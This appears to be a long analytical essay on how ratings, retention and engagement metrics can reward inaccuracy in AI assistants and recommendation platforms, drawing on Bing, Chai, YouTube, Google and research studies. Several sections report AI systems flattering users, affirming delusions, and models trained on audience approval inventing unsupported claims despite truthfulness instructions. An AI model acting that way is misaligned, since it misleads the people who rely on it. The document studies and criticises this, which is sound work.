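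People seem to judge flattery differently on reflection than in the moment. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a study in which users said they wanted more challenge and correction from chatbots. Yet in Hall and Hart's experiment, people who received a challenge enjoyed it less. Neither result alone is enough to establish what users prefer. The survey answer may express an aspiration, as when people tell researchers that they want to read more serious books, but counting only the reaction in the moment ignores what people say they want when asked calmly.

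One way to respect both is to let users choose in advance how much disagreement they want. This seems technically feasible. Lee describes a study by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti that ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and artificial users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and having the models also check their own replies increased the reduction to 77%. The study included no real patients, so the clinical benefit is unknown. Someone would also still have to choose the default for people who never open the settings.

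### Ratings given after the consequences

Asking for the rating later can also bring it closer to considered judgement. In the calculation above, the detection rate counts only users who notice a falsehood before rating. Suppose 5% of tenants notice the mistake at once, and 40% have found out a month later, after the landlord's lawyer replied. With $g=1$ and $c=4$, the falsehood gains 0.75 points in the immediate ratings and loses 1 point in the later ones, even though the same tenants apply the same standards both times.

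Waiting a month for every rating would slow training badly, so *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating the consequences. Before rating an assistant's advice, the evaluator sees a simulated account of what happens next. For instance, if an assistant assured a shopper that a television has a feature it lacks, the evaluator might learn that the shopper bought it and couldn't use the feature. The rating then reflects how the purchase turned out as well as how reassuring the advice sounded, and the assistant trains on these ratings in the usual way.

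*RLHS* tested the method in three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. It reports that the resulting assistants were significantly more useful to the people they advised than assistants trained on immediate feedback, while user satisfaction remained high. It also found some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another. The satisfaction result matters for the argument about paternalism because it means that, in these tasks, a company could make its assistant more useful without giving up much user satisfaction.

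Consultancy is a favourable case for simulation because the outcome of a purchase or a booking is fairly easy to describe. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop in many stages over a long time. The simulator is also a new proxy, which can be over-optimised as easily as any other, and if it has the same misconception as the assistant, the simulated outcome will confirm the bad advice.

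Real hindsight can also mislead users, because they may do well by luck after following bad advice. Suppose 95 of 100 influenza patients who took needless antibiotics feel well after two weeks (an invented but plausible figure). Those 95 have no reason to doubt the advice, so even if the other five all grow suspicious, the detection rate is only 5%, and the false answer may earn better ratings after two weeks than on the first day. A simulation could in principle do better than experience by also showing the evaluator what would have happened without the antibiotics. But someone would first have to get the medicine right, so that the simulation reflects the fact that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

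A company could use delayed ratings only to check the quick ones. A month after an answer, it could ask a random sample of users whether the answer still seems good, and compare their replies with their original ratings. Where ratings drop sharply, as they might for legal questions, it could give thumbs-up less weight and spend its expert-checking budget there. People who reply to the survey may differ from those who ignore it. Users would also still rate an answer well if they never learned it was wrong, as with the influenza question, so the company needs experts to check answers to such questions from the start.

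## Retention: what a returning user shows

A company can get a delayed judgement from its users without surveys by tracking who comes back. Kohavi and colleagues recommend this kind of measure, and their main example is a test at Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user in that group rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because the first results hadn't helped, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison.

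Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. By both measures, the fault looked like a success. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a team guided only by these numbers would make its search results worse on purpose. They compare the gain to raising prices in a shop, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

Sessions per user, one of the three factors in the monthly number of queries, therefore became a key part of Bing's criterion for judging tests. Another factor, the number of users, couldn't be used because the company decides how many people enter each group. Sessions per user counts return visits rather than returning users, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) classes both as retention because each records a decision to use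 the platform.

Retention thus corrected a worse proxy, and other tests at Bing suggest that it was a good one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users first put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which a fault gave users a very bad experience, and three months later the affected groups still hadn't fully recovered.

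Running a test longer gives a more precise estimate for many metrics, but it hardly helps for sessions per user, because the differences between users grow about as fast as the evidence accumulates. Bing has to put more users into each test instead.

### The case for counting returns

In August 2025, OpenAI gave the clearest recent version of the argument that people return to what serves them. The company said that it treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. It also said that its goals match its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing.

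Retention has two advantages over ratings. It covers everyone in a test, and it can reflect mistakes that users discover late. A tenant who gave a thumbs-up to a wrong answer about a deposit will probably never go back to change it, but may well stop using the assistant after getting a letter from the landlord's lawyer.

Return visits track accuracy, though, only if users discover errors, blame the platform for them and have somewhere better to go. The influenza patient who recovered after needless antibiotics never discovers the error. Someone who asks an assistant for a shop's opening hours and then finds it closed does discover the error, but may blame the shop for an outdated website. A user who blames the assistant gains little by leaving if its rivals make the same mistakes, and may have no choice if their employer pays for only one assistant. People can also return out of habit, or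 because the assistant holds their old conversations.

Some errors do affect retention. A programmer whose code crashes learns of the mistake within minutes, knows where the code came from and can try another assistant straight away.

### What an error costs in returning users

A calculation with invented figures shows how weak the pressure can be. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong, users notice 5% of the errors, and 20% of those who notice leave for good. If each visit consists of one question, the share of users lost to errors per visit is

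$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Doubling the error rate raises the loss to 0.2%. Now suppose the less accurate version also has a more agreeable tone, contradicts users less often, and so keeps an extra 0.2% of them per visit. It comes out 0.1 points ahead on retention, and a team that selects on retention will release it although one answer in five is now wrong. A gain from agreement is plausible, given that people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were readier to return to a chatbot that took their side.

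The result depends heavily on how many errors users notice.

| Share of errors that users notice | Users lost per visit by doubling errors | Net change with the more agreeable tone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 points | +0.1 points |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 50% | 1.0 points | −0.8 points |

A team that looked only at retention would reject the less accurate version by a wide margin on programming questions, where users might notice half of the errors, but might accept it on medical or legal questions. Retention works best as a check on accuracy in subjects where users can already spot errors themselves.

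Which version retains more users can also change over time. Errors drive some users away on every visit, whereas a new tone may please people only at first. If the tone brings a single gain of 0.2 percentage points, the additional errors cancel it after two visits, and after 30 visits they have driven away nearly 3% of the original users. A team that waited that long would see the accurate version retain more users. Detecting small differences early requires a very large test. If about 40% of users come back, a test needs almost 4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

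The calculation leaves out people who never saw a serious error themselves but can be driven away when it reaches the news. An A/B test can't measure this loss, because the news reaches both groups, so a company has a reason to care about accuracy that its tests don't show. But 20% may be too high a guess for how many users leave after noticing a mistake. People who have had a hundred useful answers might forgive one bad one, in which case the loss from errors is even smaller than 0.1%.

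### A chatbot selected for engagement

In 2023 the company behind Chai, an app on which people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an account of how it raised retention without measuring accuracy at all. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, state that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. They started from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. Then they proceeded in three steps:

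1. They labelled millions of past replies automatically. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking afterwards, or if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.
2. They trained a reward model to predict these labels.
3. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

No one had to rate anything by hand. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer in one test and retention rose by more than 30% in another. One test followed users for 30 days and compared three versions of the reward model with a chatbot without one.

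| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one with the longest conversations kept the fewest users. Each retention figure has a reported uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the exact gaps are unclear, but the pattern matches what happened at Bing. People can talk for longer without being more eager to come back. Avoiding requests for a different reply did more for retention than keeping the conversation going, perhaps because such a request is a direct sign of disappointment.

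If an information assistant used the same labels, neither would penalize a false answer that the user believed. The first would also penalize a correct answer so complete that the user had nothing left to ask. Irvine and colleagues also found that one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%. If people who look things up are equally impatient, an assistant that takes time to check its sources loses engagement.

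The Chai study is good evidence that a company can raise retention substantially with signals that contain no information about truth. The gains may be smaller with newer models, because GPT-J was small even in 2023 and selection may have helped so much because its replies were so uneven. The study also doesn't show how accuracy would change on a platform where people ask for facts, since people used Chai for entertainment and a made-up story didn't count as a failure.

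### What feeds reward and what users say they want

Social feeds have used engagement for longer than AI assistants have, and researchers have compared what the feeds select with what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

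Twitter users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

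Milli and colleagues expected readers of the ranked feed to feel happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies test their rankings for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. This was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that failed, and it is a reason not to assume that people are content with whatever brings them back.

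Asking users what they want wouldn't necessarily make a feed more informative either. When the researchers reordered the tweets by participants' answers, the top ten were less angry and less partisan. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. The top tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with a larger supply might do better. They measured wishes and emotions but didn't check whether the tweets were true.

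Over longer periods, retention sometimes favours better content than engagement does. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed several quality measures, including demotions of clickbait and ad-stuffed pages, from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month this group was more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years it was less active than the others. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

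These cases are the best evidence for the argument that people return to what serves them. But clickbait disappoints people as soon as they open it, whereas a well-made article with a false claim in it may disappoint nobody. The experiments therefore support the view that users eventually abandon content they recognise as bad, but provide much less evidence about errors they don't recognise.

Turning off the ranking does not solve the problem. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal rankings used quality measures as well as predictions of engagement, and the chronological feeds lost much of the protection those measures provided.

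### How YouTube changed its measure

YouTube has replaced its main measure several times, each time to repair a weakness in the previous one. At first it favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and pictures. In 2012 it switched to watch time. YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that it takes more watching as a sign that people are happier with what they found, and that more watching also means more revenue. It later reported in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues add that retention rose in the long term.

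But people also watch things they regret. In the later account, a YouTube manager recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Most viewers don't answer, so a model predicts their ratings, and the company checks the predictions against real ratings that weren't used in training. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was also working on a metric called "quality watch time" but hadn't settled how it would work. YouTube uses such metrics in deciding how to pay staff and how to build its recommendation system.

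Surveys still didn't solve the problem of accuracy, because, as YouTube acknowledges, someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube added human evaluators, who follow published guidelines and consider, among other things, whether a video is inaccurate or misleading and the speaker's reputation. Medical doctors help with health videos. A model extends these judgements to the whole site, and the judgements can overrule clicks, watch time and survey answers. After YouTube began to demote borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This drop shows that demotion reduces viewing, but it doesn't measure how often the evaluators are right.

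YouTube argues that accuracy and popularity conflict less than critics think. Its surveys indicate that most viewers don't want borderline videos, and flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-Earth videos. If YouTube is right, optimizing for retention alone would still limit the spread of many falsehoods. But this effect is weaker on a platform that learns each viewer's taste, because the platform can recommend a video that most people dislike to the few who will come back for it.

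YouTube still describes its aim mainly in terms of whether users return. According to PPC Land, a YouTube director said in September 2026 that the system aims to give users long-term value, which the company judges by whether they return and feel that the platform delivered. He also said that no single metric is a good indicator of value. The interview included no supporting data, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the evaluators' judgements carry today.

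### Predicting retention from a short test

Retention takes time to measure. Sigerson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, report that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it.

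Companies deal with this by using *surrogates*, short-run measures that stand in for a long-run outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same quantity. For example, return visits in the first two weeks can help predict return visits after six months. A *surrogate index* uses one or more early measures to forecast the long-run outcome. To check a surrogate, a company lets some tests run for months and compares the decision it would have made early with the one it would have made at the end.

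In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with the effects measured at day 63, using 1,098 versions from 200 Netflix tests. The two agreed about 95% of the time. If Netflix had chosen which changes to launch from the early data, 79% of those launched would have been real improvements at day 63, and it would have launched 65% of all such improvements.

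These figures fit together because most changes have no clear effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch. Decisions based on the early data would launch 65 of them, along with about 17 others, and miss 35. Only 52 of the 1,000 decisions would be wrong, so the agreement would still be 95%, even though a third of the good changes are lost. A high rate of agreement can therefore reflect how many changes make no difference more than how well the surrogate identifies the good ones.

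The experts at the workshop largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and pricing tests. The first is the troubling one for an information platform, because changes that affect accuracy are changes in content quality. In another case, when Facebook began to filter out less relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the comparison group. A team that decided after two weeks might have cancelled an improvement that users came to appreciate.

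Surrogates learned from past behaviour without an experiment are even riskier. Active users tend to stay active partly because they have more free time, so early activity predicts later activity even when a change that increases early activity has no effect on later activity. The music service Pandora compared several such methods with a 21-month experiment on the amount of advertising. The methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

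Companies also set *guardrail metrics*, which a change must not worsen even if it improves the target metric. Kohavi and colleagues in effect propose one when they want revenue to rise without harming sessions per user. Accuracy could also serve as a guardrail, but it would need enough checked answers to detect a decline. With 500 expert-checked answers per version, a standard test would miss a fall in accuracy from 91% to 89% about four times in five.

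### What companies check their proxies against

Recent work tries to find out where a proxy fails as well as how often. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, scores a proxy on past tests with the formula

$$R = 0.6\,C + 0.2\,D + 0.2\,(1-F).$$

$C$ measures how closely the proxy's effects and the long-term effects rise and fall together across tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. $D$ is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same direction. $F$, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect. For example, more watch time might mean that new users will stay but that heavy users are growing tired of the content.

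Amudala tested the score on two public datasets. In advertising, the best early measures scored 0.80 and 13% of user groups were fragile. In video recommendation, they scored 0.62 and 68% of groups were fragile. Decisions based on early measures still matched those based on the long-term outcome in 98% of cases on average.

That last number is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that approved every change would have scored just as well. Amudala simulated the 80 tests from existing data, and the long-term outcome favoured the change in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests. The best proxies approved every change. The fragility rate can also mislead, because it compares each group's early response with the long-term result for everybody. A group that disliked a change both early and late counts as a failure of the proxy, even though the proxy was right about that group.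 The method is useful for finding possible problems, but these data can't show that it prevents bad launches.

A more basic limit is the choice of outcome. In *PROXIMA*, the outcome was purchases in one collection and watch time or retention in the other. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as predicting the number of daily users six months later, and they note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem. A surrogate can pass such checks perfectly and still be worthless as a guide to accuracy, because no one checked it against accuracy.

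*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a measure of quality can change when it is fitted to sales. The researchers scored 60 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, all held by human agents, on seven qualities and compared the scores with whether the customer paid. Good pacing and good questions about the customer's needs correlated with sales, but remembering what the customer had said earlier didn't. The researchers then reweighted the overall score, with memory given a weight of zero, and its correlation with sales rose from 0.27 to 0.35 in the same small sample.

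This is sensible if the purpose is to predict sales, and Chen and colleagues keep a separate layer of safety checks. But if accuracy were one of the seven qualities and customers couldn't recognise it, the same procedure could remove accuracy from the score, and each step would look like an improvement in measurement.

A company could test whether retention rises with accuracy on its own platform by having experts check answers from both versions in past A/B tests, then counting how often the more accurate version also kept more users. At 1,750 hours of checking per test, 40 tests would take 70,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 experts. The company could start with subjects where users rarely notice mistakes, such as medicine and law, because the link between accuracy and returning is likely to be weakest there.

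## How the target changes without anyone deciding it

A company that rechecked its old tests might find that retention and accuracy conflict only slightly, and decide to ignore the conflict. That would be reasonable for any single test, but large platforms run thousands, and a slight bias adds up if it points the same way each time. Staff may also come to see retention as the goal, and companies may copy whichever rival has the best retention.

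### Releasing whatever passes the test

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that a company that releases only the updates that pass a retention test is optimising for retention, whatever its developers intend. An update may be a retrained model, a new feature or an extra line in the standing instructions that accompany every query, and each can change much more than its developers meant it to. Even if updates were random, keeping those that raise retention and dropping the rest would work like natural selection. For example, a developer might rewrite an instruction to make answers shorter. If the new wording also makes the assistant more agreeable, or less likely to answer "I don't know", the update is more likely to pass the test.

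Suppose that each candidate update changes accuracy and retention by random amounts, measured in standard deviations. The correlation between the two changes is −0.1, which is too weak to see in a scatter plot of the updates. The company releases every update that raises retention, which is half of them.

1. Normally distributed changes that are above zero average $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so a released update raises retention by 0.80 on average.
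2. Each unit of retention comes with an average of −0.1 units of accuracy, so a released update lowers accuracy by 0.08 on average.
3. After $n$ releases, the expected loss of accuracy is $0.08n$, while the random ups and downs of the individual updates produce a spread of about $\sqrt{n}$.

| Released updates | Expected change in retention | Expected change in accuracy | Random spread in accuracy | Chance that accuracy has fallen |
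|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −0.08 | 1 | 53% |
| 50 | +40 | −4 | 7 | 71% |
| 500 | +400 | −40 | 22 | 96% |

Of every 100 released updates, about 53 lower accuracy and 47 raise it, so a team reviewing releases one by one would see nothing odd. After 50 releases, the average loss is smaller than the random variation, and accuracy may well have gone up by luck. After 500, it would rarely have gone up. If one unit is a tenth of a percentage point, an assistant that began with 91% of its answers correct would be at about 90.6% after 50 releases and 87% after 500.

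The calculation assumes that the changes are normally distributed, that updates are independent, that their effects add up and that the correlation stays the same. Real updates may overlap, in which case adding their effects counts the same damage twice. Retention tests are also noisy. If half of the variation in measured retention is noise, the loss per release drops from 0.08 to about 0.056. A company may also reject updates for other reasons, including a failed accuracy test.

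The sign of the correlation matters most. If the correlation were +0.1, which is plausible for a programming assistant whose users notice errors, the same 500 releases would raise accuracy by 40 units. It is more likely to be negative once a team has already made the changes that improve both qualities.

Paleka pointed out that each test provides only one bit of information, release or don't release, and he doubted that such tests had done much to shape how models behave so far. He thought this might change, since OpenAI had just bought Statsig, a company that makes software for A/B tests. He counted 92 changes to Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code in October 2025. At that rate, 500 changes would take less than six months, though he didn't know how many of them had to pass a retention test. He inferred from how the software industry works that retention and engagement are the main measures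 in these tests, and OpenAI has confirmed that it watches return visits.

One bit per update is far too little to teach a model a complicated new behaviour, but it is enough to push a single quantity slowly in one direction, since the calculation above uses exactly one bit per update. The small amount of information therefore limits what new behaviours testing can create more than how far it can make accuracy drift. Training on ratings carries much more information and can both create new behaviours and make accuracy drift.

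A company can look for this drift by comparing versions released far apart. It could keep last year's assistant and have experts check its answers and the current version's on questions whose correct answers haven't changed. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 91% to 87% takes about 950 checked answers per version, or roughly 480 hours of work in total. That is practical once a year but not for each of 500 updates.

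### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Someone will order such a check only if they remember that retention and accuracy are different. Researchers in management accounting call it *surrogation* when people lose sight of a difference like this and treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. A manager who is supposed to improve customer satisfaction may begin by watching a survey score and end up believing that the score is customer satisfaction.

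In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) tested this with two experiments on managers' decisions, in which a measure imperfectly reflected a company's strategy. They varied whether pay depended on the measure, and whether it depended on one measure or several. Participants tended to act as if the measure were the strategy, even when the choice with the best score worked against the strategy, and tying pay to the measure strengthened this tendency. Self-interest can't fully explain the tendency, because it persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when maximising the measure cost participants money.

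Participants confused the measure with the strategy less often when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategy. In a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, people who had helped to choose the strategy were also less prone to surrogation, but just taking part in the discussion didn't help. Paul Black and colleagues later found that surrogation can occur even when pay isn't tied to a measure. Managers may start to treat a measure as the goal just because they see it, even after hearing that it counts no more than other measures.

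Adopting several measures won't necessarily keep a platform focused on accuracy. Thumbs-up ratings, return visits and conversation length all record how users respond. A team that watches all three may be less likely to confuse retention with success but just as likely to forget accuracy. To prevent that, at least one measure would have to come from people who check answers.

The participants in these experiments weren't building search engines or assistants, so the results show that the tendency exists but not how common it is in companies that do. Surrogation can also be deliberate. In a field study of 27 managers, executives had designed their dashboards so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy, and the managers below them thought that well-chosen measures improved their work. This can be sensible as long as the measure is good. The danger is that the people best placed to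 notice when it stops being good are those who see it every day, and they have been encouraged to treat it as the strategy.

OpenAI argues that returning users show that ChatGPT is useful. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and evidence could count against it. A team that had fallen into surrogation would define "useful" as "people come back", which would make the claim true by definition.

### How careless methods spread among honest scientists

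A company may resist all of this and still lose ground to one that doesn't. Scientists have a similar problem, because universities and funders reward publications partly in place of sound findings, which are harder to count. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses a simulation to test whether these rewards alone could make research worse. It assumes that no scientist cheats, or even changes methods in response to the rewards.

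The simulation has 100 laboratories, and one in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort $e$ between 1 and 100, and a power $W$, which is its chance of detecting a true effect. Its false-positive rate, the chance that it finds support for a false hypothesis, is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}.$$

More effort reduces false positives but slows work, because the chance of starting a study in any period is $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With power fixed at 0.8, these rules give the following figures for laboratories that test only new hypotheses.

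| Effort | False-positive rate | Publications per 100 periods | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In each period one laboratory closes. The simulation then draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most accumulated rewards founds a new one that inherits its methods with small random changes. All the laboratories started with an effort of 75. Over a million periods, effort fell towards its minimum, and by the end most published findings were false.

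Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, with laboratories repeating each other's studies. Effort still collapsed, even though journals published every replication and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. Requiring a quarter or even half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Under such penalties, careful laboratories can score higher on average, but a few careless ones always escape detection and score highest of all, and new laboratories copy them.

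Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite five decades of calls for larger studies. They call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and add that plenty of good research survives because careers also depend on other things, such as the esteem of colleagues.

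The simulation supports the claim that a whole field can drift even if everyone in it is honest, but it fits platforms less well in one respect. A laboratory in the model runs perhaps 60 to 80 studies in its lifetime, few enough that luck can hide its mistakes. An assistant answers millions of questions, so luck evens out. If users caught errors as reliably as replication does, a careless assistant could hardly escape the penalty, but users often miss them.

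### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to truthfulness when language models learn from an audience's choices. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, and gave them three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source. Training went as follows:

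1. The model wrote two versions of each text.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both versions and chose one.
3. The model learned to imitate the version that the majority preferred. In a second variant, it also learned to predict the comments.

The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals on new material and had GPT-4o check the texts for problems. The table shows the results for models that learned from both choices and comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. Flagged texts are deceptive or unfair pitches in the sales task, and texts with figures that don't appear in the source in the other two.

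| Model and task | Gain with the audience | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model won more often and made more unsupported claims. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78. But Llama's social media posts became more popular and less likely to contain invented figures, so popularity and accuracy don't have to conflict.

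The largest change El and Zou report is an increase in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%. They express it as a 188.6% rise, which sounds more dramatic. All the rates are low, and some of the differences are tiny. Qwen's increase in the sales task is about four more pitches in a thousand. The check for disinformation is also narrow because it detects only numbers that aren't in the source. It would flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim without a figure.

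The choice of audience also affected the results. In the main experiment, the simulated people had short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again became more popular, and misleading sales pitches and populist language again increased. But invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and those in social media posts increased in only one of four cases.

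In the sales task, 38 human participants chose the trained Llama's descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make text more appealing to real people too. However, the participants never received the product, so they couldn't be disappointed by it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise inventions, which might reduce the problem. Their experiment is good evidence that training on approval can override an instruction to be truthful, at least in small models and with an audience that can't check the claims.

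### When somebody does decide

One objection is that targets don't change by themselves. Managers set them every quarter and often know what they are giving up. Google emails used as evidence in the antitrust case show how openly managers can make this choice.

Before the dispute began, Ben Gomes, then head of Google's search team, told two colleagues that a focus on growth was right but that putting the benefit to users first was critical (Gomes, 2018). In early February 2019, with revenue weak, finance staff asked the search team for a few million more daily users in the United States and Germany. Another proposed goal was to increase commercial queries, those from people who may want to buy something, by 2% that year.

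Shashi Thakur, an executive on the search team, objected that no setting in the product could deliver a precise number of users. The team could aim for a precise number of users only by "hacking" engagement, and it could aim for a precise number of queries only by giving up its work on helping people finish sooner. He compared search to a shopping mall, where customers who find things quickly look at fewer products per visit but come back more often and buy more in the long run. Bing's engineers had used the same reasoning when they chose sessions per user over queries.

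His colleague Nick Fox said the advertising team felt that it was doing all it could to raise revenue per search, but that the search team was doing too little to raise the number of searches. Gomes (2019) answered that aspiring to more queries and users was good, but that the team was "getting too close to the money". He wrote that he was becoming concerned "that growth is all we are thinking about". By then the 2% figure had disappeared from the draft company-wide goals. The stated reason was that a leak might raise investors' expectations, and Thakur still wanted an internal goal that included query growth. The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports that the Justice Department was interested in these emails because more queries can mean more revenue.

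The pressure had grown by May. Seven months earlier, Google had changed the address bar in its Chrome browser, which reduced the number of searches. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed that undoing the change would be worse for users. He proposed other changes that he expected to both help users and increase searches. Dischler (2019), writing for the advertising side, replied that these wouldn't be enough to meet the quarter's revenue plan. He asked whether undoing the change was worth reconsidering: "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He also said he hadn't pushed harder because he didn't want to poison any team's culture. The exchange ends without a decision.

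Sabharwal conceded that, knowing what they knew now, his team probably wouldn't have launched the address-bar change until they could balance it with others that raised queries. That concession may matter more than the dispute itself. A team that follows this rule holds back improvements because they reduce searching, so query volume has become part of its target.

Google has since replied to an article by the technology critic Ed Zitron, who quotes the reply in *In Response To Google*. In it, Google denies that advertising systems affect the unpaid search results and cites testimony from the trial. Gomes testified that he had never liked queries as a measure of growth, because some changes that are good for users reduce them. He had once listed ways to raise queries, such as turning off spelling correction, but as things Google would never do. Dischler testified that the team behind the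 unpaid results works independently and takes no data from the advertising team. Zitron answers that advertising executives pressured the search team nonetheless.

Both accounts can be true, because managers can choose projects that will bring in more queries even if the software that ranks pages uses no advertising data. Gomes also testified that Google had no way of growing queries directly except by doing a better job with search, which is harder to accept. But according to slides prepared at Google on the 2019 goals, it is easy to drive short-term query growth that is bad for users, and the bug at Bing had produced such growth. Gomes may have meant growth that lasts.

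The objection is partly right. These executives understood the difference between queries and good service and argued about it at length, so surrogation doesn't explain what they did. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update also involved a deliberate choice. But accuracy doesn't come up in the unredacted text of either exchange at Google. People can knowingly choose a target without considering how it will affect accuracy. The dispute also shows why it helps to have people in the process. Thakur and Sabharwal could object to a bad trade, which they couldn't have done if a rule automatically released whatever passed a test.

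### When readers learn the truth

Competition can also reward accuracy. A newspaper or an assistant that is often wrong may get a bad reputation and lose its audience to a more accurate one. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in a 2006 model of the news media that this depends on whether readers ever learn the truth. If they don't, they judge a source partly by whether its reports seem plausible. An outlet that wants to look reliable then has a reason to tell readers what they already believe.

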